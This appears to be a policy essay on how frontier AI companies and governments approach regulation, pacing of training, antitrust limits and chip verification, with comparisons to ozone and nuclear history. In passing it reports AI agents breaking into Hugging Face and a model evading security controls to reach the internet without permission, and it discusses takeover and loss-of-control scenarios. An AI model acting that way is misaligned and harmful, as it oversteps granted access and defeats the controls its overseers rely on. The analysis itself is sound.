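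The group's main reason for doubt is a different one, that it is unclear who could have captured the value the world gave up. Much of the benefit of cheaper nuclear power would have gone to the public through cleaner air. A vaccine two months earlier might have brought Pfizer or Moderna billions of dollars, out of a social gain in the trillions. Nobody was earning money from cooling the planet, so opponents of the experiments faced no equivalent of Ethyl. These cases are good evidence that societies sometimes forgo large benefits, but much weaker evidence that a company would agree to give up a technology it already profits from.

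## Frontier AI companies that ask for rules, and those that oppose them

Some companies that earn money from frontier AI have asked governments to restrict it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have gone furthest, and each has also held back some of its own work. Google, Microsoft and Meta want different or fewer rules. A company may ask for a rule because it fears a worse one or, like the owners of the HFO patents, because it expects to profit. It may also believe the danger is real.

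### From licences to pacing, 2023 to September 2026

The first requests were for licensing, under which a company may train or release a model only with the approval of a public or publicly supervised body. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That year Microsoft proposed a regulator to license both powerful models and the data centres that train them, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of five companies' proposals. OpenAI's leaders also suggested international inspections, Business Standard reports.

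Congress passed no such law, and by 2025 much of the industry was lobbying against regulation. In March 2025, Google asked the Trump administration to override state laws on frontier models, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. The Senate then considered a moratorium on state AI laws, but its supporters could not find even 50 votes, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, campaigned against the moratorium, and his company backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. The California and New York laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

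In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough and that the government should treat frontier models as it treats airliners. An agency or an approved private tester would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. This is slightly weaker than licensing, because a developer that passed the tests could release its model unless the government objected, whereas under licensing it would have to wait for approval. The difference may be small if officials can delay the tests.

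President Trump preferred a voluntary arrangement. That same month he signed an order inviting developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026) and called for mandatory national rules on 9 September (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026).

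Three days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI was now helping to build its successors, which had sped up progress since the summer, and that he feared a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that the United States seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic promised to do the first of these on its own. Altman said OpenAI would do the same and would postpone its stock-market listing until 2027, according to WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

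Later that month OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Companies that disagreed about almost everything else all signed it, which suggests that they gave up little by signing.

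### The announcements of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He said that no security incident had caused the delay and he would extend it if the company had not made enough progress on safety by January. Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

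| | What it gave up or delayed | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model, for at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models; use of each new frontier model to improve its successors, for 14 days | Smaller research projects; safety research with new models; sales of existing models |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, from September; its stock-market listing, until 2027; secrecy about one measure of its progress | Work towards more capable models; sales of existing ones |

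It is hard to say how much Anthropic gives up by delaying. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. But smaller-scale research will recover some of the lost time, as Amodei acknowledged in a note reported by UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company also stopped general releases just after launching two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November.

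Anthropic had completed a record stock-market listing on 19 November, raising $81 billion. Its shares rose 5 per cent on the day of the essay, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. Investors apparently did not see the delay as a serious loss, though shares move for many reasons. The company also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security teams, and more than 100 others were to follow.

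The 14-day wait is an experiment in slowing recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference between 14 days and 60 to pressure from investors and competitors.

How much a wait slows research depends on how much the new model would speed it up. Suppose a company finishes a model every 180 days, and researchers work either 1.5 or 5 times as fast with each new model as with the one before. During the wait, they keep using the previous model.

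| Wait | Research lost if the new model makes work 1.5 times as fast | Research lost if it makes work 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 60 days | 11 per cent | 27 per cent |
| 90 days | 17 per cent | 40 per cent |

If AI speeds up research only modestly, a 14-day wait hardly matters. The wait matters more as AI does more of the research, which is presumably why Amodei compared it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If AI systems could build a successor in 30 days, a 60-day wait could make each generation take up to 90 days. These figures hold only if nobody gets around the rule, for example by training a slightly weaker model that does not count as advancing the frontier.

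OpenAI's proposal is less definite. Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that people could lose control even of a system that shares their aims, if it became too far beyond their understanding. They want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing successive thresholds of capability. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so better models score lower. OpenAI will publish its own scores over time, even though they are commercially sensitive, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

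Perplexity scores depend on the test text, so they can be compared only if companies use the same text and keep it out of their training data. Perplexity also does not directly measure whether a model can attack a computer network. OpenAI gave no figure for any threshold. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that Amodei gave no figures either for the capability limits he wants alongside the waiting period.

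### Which companies want which rules

The main disagreement is over whether anyone outside a company should be able to stop it from releasing a model.

| Company | Who would check its models | Could they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A government agency, or private testers that the government approves | Yes, and training and internal use too |
| OpenAI | The existing federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more resources | Not stated |
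| Google | A new body that the industry would fund and the government would supervise | No, developers would certify their own models |
| Microsoft, in 2023 | A new regulator | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| Meta | Government staff, who would see partly trained models | No |

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead. Google's plan includes annual audits, but at first the auditors would mainly check whether a company had followed its own procedures. Google has also kept up its pace, with four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November by the count of Freedom Bunker, a partisan site. Anthropic stopped general releases without a promise that Google would do the same.

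The companies' other businesses help explain the division. Google, Microsoft and Meta earned large profits before frontier AI and could survive a ban on it, but Anthropic and OpenAI probably could not. Rules that make a disaster or a ban less likely therefore benefit these two the most, but a rule that slowed them and not their rivals would also hurt them the most.

Anthropic's leading position gives it another reason to act first. Amodei says that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, restraint helps Anthropic recruit scarce researchers, which partly offsets what it gives up. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also pushes its competitors to race faster to build more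 capable systems. A leading company that broke with its industry over CFCs or leaded petrol did not have this problem, because it was trying to leave the hazardous market, whereas Anthropic wants to stay ahead in its own.

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run, have different interests. Pielemeier and colleagues list the Canadian developer Cohere among the competitors that have pushed back against the large companies' proposals. Google joined a statement in July 2026 endorsing open-weight models, and Microsoft has acknowledged a tension between openness and security but has not resolved it.

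Amodei's programme could reduce chip makers' sales, because slower training would lower demand at home and he also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, signed the voluntary accord, which contains no such limits.

Companies that use AI have formed their own council. Their interests resemble those of refrigerator makers in the 1980s, who could accept a change of gas but not the loss of their supply before a replacement was ready. A bank that has built its systems around one company's model would want to keep that model and would care less about when the next one arrives. It would also want a choice of suppliers, which gives it a reason to oppose rules that only the largest developers can afford to follow.

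### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. Their sincerity does not settle whether the accusation is right, because people can honestly believe in a rule that also enriches them.

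Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made the charge in more detail after the November essay. He argued that rules only a few companies could afford to follow would let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei had written pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who could switch it off.

Anthropic's draft bill, which the company published with Amodei's June essay, is better evidence than anyone's motives of whether its proposed rules would shut out newcomers. The bill applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending. It would exempt small companies like Argil and most university laboratories. Rules that shut out newcomers usually burden small firms, so the charge looks weak on this point.

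The burden falls on a company that grows past the threshold. If tests, audits and security cost $50 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend a tenth of its revenue on them. Anthropic, at its sales rate for July to September, would spend less than 0.1 per cent. The true cost is unknown, but much of it would not rise with sales, so it would favour the largest firms, as Salop and Scheffman described. A growing developer might stay below the threshold or sell itself to a larger company. Congress could reduce the effect by phasing in the duties as a company grows, or by paying for the tests.

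The draft would also override some state laws. National companies generally prefer one rule to fifty, as refrigerant makers did before Congress restricted HFCs in 2020. If the federal rule were weak, overriding the states would benefit every large developer and harm the public. Anthropic says it accepts an override only if federal law is at least as strict as its own proposal. In November Amodei went further, writing that federal law should be mostly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to do more in most areas. That position is hard to reconcile with regulatory capture, although "in most areas" allows exceptions that would matter a great deal.

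The likely effect on open-weight models is the strongest evidence for the critics. Anthropic can watch how customers use Claude, refuse dangerous requests and withdraw a model that turns out to be unsafe. A developer that has published a model's weights can do none of this. Testers who asked what a criminal could do with each model might therefore approve a capability in Anthropic's model and reject the same capability in an open one. The draft's requirements to protect weights and to report their theft within 15 days make little sense for a company that gives its weights away. A large open-weight developer could therefore have to stop publishing its best models, and some of its users would probably switch to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

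But the different treatment would reflect a difference in risk, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The rule resembles the limit on refrigerants in European cars, which protected the climate and also enriched the owners of HFO patents. Legislators could have open models tested for the specific dangers named in the bill and restrict only the models that pose them. They could also ask whether a model adds to what criminals can already download, so that a company could not use the law to remove a harmless competitor.

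Amodei has answered the charge in several ways. He would apply the rules only to frontier companies. He opposes any weakening of ordinary liability law, so a company that obeyed the regulations could still be sued for negligence. An industry that had captured its regulator would normally ask for protection from such suits. In June he also wanted the government's blocking power limited to the four named dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism, which answers part of Le Pogam's complaint. Anthropic's framework would assign assessors to companies at random, so no company could choose a friendly one. OpenAI says it wants a competitive industry, not a race with a single winner.

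Mowshowitz has the opposite worry, that the rules would not constrain the large companies enough. He expects a determined developer to satisfy a requirement for risk reports with paperwork, and says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and keeps another for its own use. This objection applies more to Google's plan than to Anthropic's, because under Google's plan developers would pay for the supervisor and certify themselves.

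The waiting period is the part of Amodei's programme that least fits the charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic uses its own models heavily in research, and the wait would apply to models that advance the frontier. A company in second place could keep using its latest model while the leader waited. The wait would therefore put Anthropic at a disadvantage for as long as it led, unless rivals found the rule harder to follow for some other reason.

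### Is a harsher rule credible?

In the example from the section on central technologies, a company would accept a limit on recursive self-improvement if it thought the chance of a much harsher rule was more than about 19 per cent. The harshest proposal now before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities in most areas or could disempower humanity. It would also stop the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and developers would then need the department's approval to deploy their systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what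 the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* calls the "corporate death penalty".

The bill, or one like it, probably has well under a 19 per cent chance of becoming law before 2029. Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that Trump had told the United Nations the day before that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". The Bulgarian report says that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and Casar wants them to make the bill a priority. But Trump could veto it until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Many Democrats may also prefer something milder.

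The threat is more serious in later years. Possible 2028 presidential candidates have been publishing plans to regulate AI, and in September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending bills. Another incident like the Hugging Face attack, with real victims, could change votes quickly. Companies signing data centre contracts have to think beyond 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI could reasonably treat a strict law as unlikely this year but quite likely within ten years.

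Some of the companies' own staff have endorsed the stricter bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Employees also profit from the technology and could lose their jobs under a ban. Few workers at Boeing or Ethyl asked Congress to close their programmes.

State laws are a more immediate but milder threat. California's and New York's laws deal mainly with disclosure, and Anthropic supported both, so fear of them can't explain why it wants stricter federal rules. State laws matter more to companies that oppose regulation. OpenAI now suggests that states act first, passing similar laws that build towards a national standard. A company that expected Congress to do nothing might reasonably prefer that to fifty different laws.

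Trump's opposition to guardrails therefore weakens the threat but has not stopped Anthropic and OpenAI from asking for rules. Most oil companies backed the repeal of the methane rules when a friendly administration offered it. By contrast, Anthropic asked for binding limits while the President was offering voluntary ones, which is evidence of conviction, or at least of a longer view of its interests. This evidence is limited, because a company risks little by asking for a law that the President will probably refuse to sign. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence, since the company bore the cost itself. The way all the companies act will reveal more if Congress comes close to passing a bill.

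### Why the companies cannot simply agree to slow down

If Anthropic and OpenAI both want a slower pace, they could in principle sign a contract, but it might violate antitrust law. Amodei seemed to be alluding to this when he wrote in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals not to train new models for six weeks looks much like a promise to limit output.

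Good intentions may be no defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Antitrust law had already stopped American carmakers from sharing information about smog controls. Courts have good reason to distrust agreements between rivals on how fast to improve their products, because such agreements usually harm the public.

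Competition makes it hard for a company to be careful alone. Suppose each of two developers earns 100 if both race, and 110 if both wait, because a disaster is then less likely. If only one waits, it earns 70 and its rival earns 125. Each earns more by racing, whatever the other does, and the law may forbid a contract in which both agree to wait. OpenAI describes a similar difficulty when it says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

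Companies can still announce their own limits separately, and others may follow their example if they decide independently. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators is probably lawful, because admitting evaluators does not reduce what either company sells. Companies may also lobby together for a law that binds them all. Such a law would solve the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a waiting period set by Congress is not making an agreement with its rivals. It would also apply to companies like Google and Meta that do not want to join a voluntary slowdown.

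Congress could instead exempt supervised safety agreements from antitrust law, which would be quicker to write than full regulation. But an exemption would only permit a slowdown, so a single large developer could defeat the slowdown by refusing to join. The exemption could also let the leading companies use safety as a cover for dividing the market or keeping prices up. An official would have to approve each agreement and end it when it was no longer justified, and the present administration has shown little interest in slowing AI developers down.

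## Substitutes, payments and verification for frontier AI

A federal law could bind every American developer, but it would not bind China or provide a replacement for the models people gave up. Governments faced similar difficulties over CFCs, so people who want limits on AI often cite the Montreal Protocol. *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a Your Undivided Attention podcast episode with the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon, treats the protocol as a hopeful example.

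### Was Montreal an easy case?

On the treaty's anniversary in September 2024, Tom Dlal praised it on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader replied that CFCs had been "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because a few companies made them in a few plants and could easily switch to substitutes. Another answered that AI is also concentrated, with a handful of leading laboratories in one country, so governments could pause them for a while without much difficulty.

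Frontier AI has few producers, especially of hardware, which makes it easier to monitor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that regulators could concentrate on the 5 to 10 largest companies, and that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on only one to three firms. By comparison, each of the goods on the main international control list for nuclear exports has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But Chinese developers are now only 6 to 12 months behind the Americans, so pausing laboratories in one country would no longer be enough. Having few producers also doesn't make an industry willing to stop. Two companies made about 80 per cent of American lead additives, and both fought the limits in court.

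Switching to substitutes was harder for CFC makers than is sometimes suggested. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* argues that the Montreal Protocol pushed companies towards goals they could not meet when they started, while allowing temporary exemptions for essential uses with no alternative. That fits DuPont's record, since in 1986 it had a substitute in the laboratory but none on sale.

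Chemists in 1986 knew that chlorine destroyed ozone and that a gas could cool a refrigerator without containing any, so they knew what to look for in a substitute. The hazards of AI are harder to separate from its uses. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software for engineers to repair can also find them for a thief. A treaty might still prompt research on safer systems, as Dugoua found the Montreal Protocol did for CFC substitutes, but only if such systems are possible.

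### What people could use instead

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a strict international limit on AI training. It is by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that favours halting the development of more powerful AI. Governments would prohibit training runs above a certain amount of computing power, but people could keep using today's models, and developers could still train small models or ones meant for narrow, safe purposes.

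Existing models are the substitute with the best evidence behind it, because customers already pay for them. Anthropic could keep selling all its current products under a halt. But if the best models stopped improving while cheaper competitors caught up, prices would fall, as the price of HFC-134a did once more producers could make it. That would benefit customers but not the leading developers.

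Existing models may also not be safe enough to leave alone. Barnett assumes they are, but he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a directly harmful one. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so on a strict reading some models already on sale might meet his definition.

Narrow systems have worked very well in particular fields. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A collection of such systems could preserve much of AI's benefit to medicine. It would not do the work that earns general models their revenue, such as writing a company's software or answering its customers' letters. Narrow systems can also be dangerous, since a tool for designing proteins might help someone design a toxin.

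The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a different design, which he calls "Scientist AI". It would estimate how likely a statement is to be true and explain why, without pursuing goals of its own. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. At LawZero's launch, Scientist AI was a research programme with no product to compare with the leading models. Customers increasingly pay for agents that carry out tasks, which such a system would not do by itself. A user could also make it act much like an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve an aim and then taking that action.

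None of these would necessarily satisfy a government. A firm that uses AI to process invoices is no worse off when its model stops improving, unless its competitors have a better one, but a government that uses AI to defend its networks has to worry about the best model its enemies have. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing an army of Second World War Marines. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) warns mid-sized economies that they could face widening economic and military gaps if they limit their use of frontier systems to avoid depending on foreigners.

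Nixon could renounce biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did because the United States had nuclear ones. Nuclear weapons might also protect a country that fell behind in AI, unless its rival's AI systems could find its submarines or disrupt its command network. Nobody outside government can say how likely that is, and a cautious general would probably assume they could. Existing models could therefore replace new ones for military purposes only if the rival had also stopped building new ones and could prove it.

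### Limiting the speed

A government that cannot offer a substitute can still limit how fast a technology grows. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) make a mathematical case for this in *Technology Speed Limits*. People learn about a new technology by using it more and by waiting for its effects to appear. Using it more is risky if they can't undo it, and waiting delays the benefits. The firm in their model either bears less of the harm than society does or captures more of the gain, so it may expand too fast.

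In this invented example, a technology has a 60 per cent chance of being safe. For each tenth of full use, a safe technology earns society and the firm 10 each a year, while a harmful one costs society 15 and the firm 5. Nobody can reduce use once it has grown, and one year of limited use shows whether the technology is safe. The table gives totals over two years.

| | Full use at once | A tenth of full use for a year, then full use only if safe |
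|---|---|---|
| Society, if the technology is safe | 200 | 110 |
| Society, if it is harmful | −300 | −30 |
| Society, on average | 0 | 54 |
| Firm, if the technology is safe | 200 | 110 |
| Firm, if it is harmful | −100 | −10 |
| Firm, on average | 80 | 62 |

Left alone, the firm chooses full use at once, although society does much better with the limit. The firm loses only 18 of its expected 80 under the limit. By the formula from the first section, it should accept the limit if it thinks a complete ban, which would leave it with nothing, is more than 22.5 per cent likely.

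Koh and Sanguanmoo prove a more general result. When the regulator doesn't know what the firm has privately learned or how far the firm's interests differ from society's, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives gives the best worst-case guarantee. If the firm goes slower than the cap, society benefits too, because the firm has kept open the option of stopping. This cap is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. Slower growth also gives people time to reduce the harm, and the result still holds when they add this to the model.

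The model has one firm and one regulator, the regulator can see how far the firm has gone, and no foreign rival overtakes the firm while it waits. A firm or country that expected to be overtaken would lose far more than 18 and would need a much stronger threat before it agreed. The case for a speed limit therefore depends on applying it to the main competitors at once and being able to check that they comply.

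### Payments that buy consent and payments that repair harm

Rich countries paid India and China to join the ozone treaty because the two governments would otherwise have stayed out. Some proposals for AI would also use payments to win consent, while others would help people whom AI has harmed.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", proposes that states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together withhold the essential inputs from states that refuse to join. Amodei proposes a similar coalition of democracies, whose members would share chips and the machines for making them, give one another faster access to useful AI products, and deny the hardware to adversaries. Both plans combine a reward for joining with a penalty for staying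 out, as the Montreal Protocol eventually did.

Chips are an awkward form of payment, however, because the recipient can use them to train the models the agreement is meant to limit, whereas the sealskins that Canada and Japan received in 1911 could not be used to hunt seals. A coalition could put the chips in data centres that inspectors monitor, or pay in medicines and access to finished models instead. Amodei's plan is also meant to keep democracies ahead, so countries outside the coalition may see it as an attempt to outcompete them rather than an offer to join.

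Unequal terms also carry a political risk. The Kyoto climate treaty did not require China to cut its emissions, and Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* describes the American backlash that followed. The ozone treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, which was tolerable because they had caused little of the damage. The United States would hardly offer its closest competitor in AI the same delay.

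Governments could also pay AI companies to pause development of new models, as Germany paid its lignite companies. Anthropic and OpenAI together sell about $108 billion a year at their recent rate. If a year without new models cost them a quarter of those sales, full compensation would be $27 billion, about six times what the Multilateral Fund has approved since 1991. But a halt would also save them the cost of training, so their net loss could be much smaller. A government that paid for each cancelled training run would give developers a reason to plan more runs, much as the HFC-23 credits rewarded factories for making waste gas. It would be safer to pay for a fixed delay, based on plans that developers had filed before anyone proposed the payment.

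Most of the payments Amodei proposes are for workers. He suggests wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take lower-paid jobs, along with training grants and tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support, perhaps funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. If a worker lost a job that paid $80,000 and found one that paid $55,000, full wage insurance would pay $25,000 a year. Covering a million such workers would cost $25 billion a year, nearly a quarter of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined annual sales.

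The restriction on coal would have put German miners out of work, so paying them made it easier to pass. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI lose them because it hasn't been restricted. Paying them is fair, and Amodei says he wants to slow job losses as well as compensate for them. But paying them would probably make people more willing to tolerate AI, which would reduce public pressure for limits. Anthropic's promise to cover the increases in electricity prices that its data centres cause would probably have the same effect. The workers who might need to be paid to accept a restriction are the engineers, builders and chip makers whose jobs depend on the next generation of models.

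### What inspectors could check

Barnett argues that governments could restrain AI now if they decided they had to, but may soon lose the ability. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which draw a lot of power and are mostly in a few large data centres. Running a finished model can take only a few chips. Inspectors therefore have a much better chance of preventing a dangerous model from being trained than of controlling it afterwards.

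| What inspectors would check | What makes it possible today | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | A few factories make nearly all of the most advanced ones | New ways of making chips, which usually take decades to mature |
| Chips already sold | Most computing power is in a few large data centres | Smuggling, stockpiling, secret military sites |
| Large training runs | They need many chips working together | Training spread over many small sites, more efficient methods |
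| What a known data centre is doing | Monitoring may be able to tell training from ordinary use | Tampering, or rivals' distrust of the monitors |
| Research on better methods | Few people can advance the frontier | Classified programmes, or AI systems that do the research |
| Deletion of a dangerous model | Very little | A copy of a large model fits on an ordinary hard drive |

Of these problems, more efficient training methods are the hardest to undo. Erdil and Besiroglu also expect them to weaken limits on computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A dangerous model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 after three years at the slow end of that range, or about 28 after two years at the fast end. Inspectors could find 3,700 chips with some effort, but someone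 could hide 28 in a cupboard. The range is so wide that nobody can say how long a limit based on computing power would work. A halt on large runs might also slow the improvement in training methods, if researchers need large experiments to find better ones.

Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose control, and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. These are continued progress in training methods, the discovery of a much more efficient kind of AI, the development of a dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can act independently. He thinks governments could recover from others, such as a refusal to accept inspectors. Since nobody can predict when the point of no return will come, he recommends acting early, and argues that preparing to restrain AI would cost little now.

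The burden of preparation depends on what it includes. Keeping a register of chips would be a small burden. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would require restricting research. Governments would then have to interview scientists about their work and decide which ideas they may pursue. He also wants a high level of certainty because he considers human extinction possible. He acknowledges that a government would need far less inspection if it only wanted companies to report their test results.

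If rivals did not trust the monitoring equipment, they could instead switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. That would be convincing, but it would also remove the main substitute, the use of existing models, because those models need chips to run. Good monitoring therefore makes a restriction less burdensome as well as more reliable.

Inspectors can count chips, but they had nothing comparable to count under the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union could hide its biological weapons programme in what looked like a drug company, whereas a data centre big enough for frontier training is hard to disguise. Military data centres would be the main difficulty, because armed forces do not want foreign inspectors in them.

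### The state as beneficiary

The governments that would have to agree to such inspections also profit from AI. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that the United States and China both see AI as essential to global dominance, while middle powers are counting on it for economic growth. Britain defended ICI's CFCs in the ozone talks even though CFCs were a small part of the British economy, so governments with far more at stake in AI will probably bargain harder.

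President Trump, whose administration calls AI "super intelligence" or "SI", told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins". He was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*, *The Epoch Times*). The armed forces have their own interest in AI, and in September the Pentagon announced a new command for autonomous warfare. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay at the frontier because they are the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

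China's leader, Xi Jinping, has called for AI to stay "always under human control" and for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he has also offered to help developing countries build their own AI and proposed a shared community for open-source models among the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia and India. The Multilateral Fund paid poorer countries to give up a hazardous product, while Xi's offer would help them adopt one. The offer may win China friends, but each capable open-weight model would also add to the number that inspectors cannot withdraw from use.

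The two governments would also want different limits. A ban on all larger training runs would preserve the American lead, and China could see it as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put all dangerous nuclear activity under the control of an international body. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to make American dominance permanent. A speed limit that bound only the most advanced models would let China catch up, which the United States would resist.

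Governments can change their minds about restricting a technology when they begin to profit from a substitute. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that China refused binding climate targets for years and now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. AI has no comparable product yet, but a country that led in safer systems would have a reason to want rules that favoured those systems.

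### What came of the autumn talks

In September 2026, as Xi arrived in Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Yet *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that officials had just held a first AI dialogue. On 25 and 26 September, the two governments announced that the dialogue would continue in November and that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the Americans wrote "SI" and the Chinese wrote "AI".

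On 10 November, a week before he left for China, Bessent said he hoped to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This may be difficult. Hatz describes a study of nuclear safety cooperation which found that sharing complex safety technology takes a great deal of trust, because each side risks exposing secrets. For example, a test of how well a model can attack a power grid also shows the other side what the model can do.

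On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. China threatened countermeasures. Verifying an AI agreement would require similar tracking of chips, but the United States is doing it to stay ahead. China has little reason to help with a chip register that the United States would use to deny it more chips.

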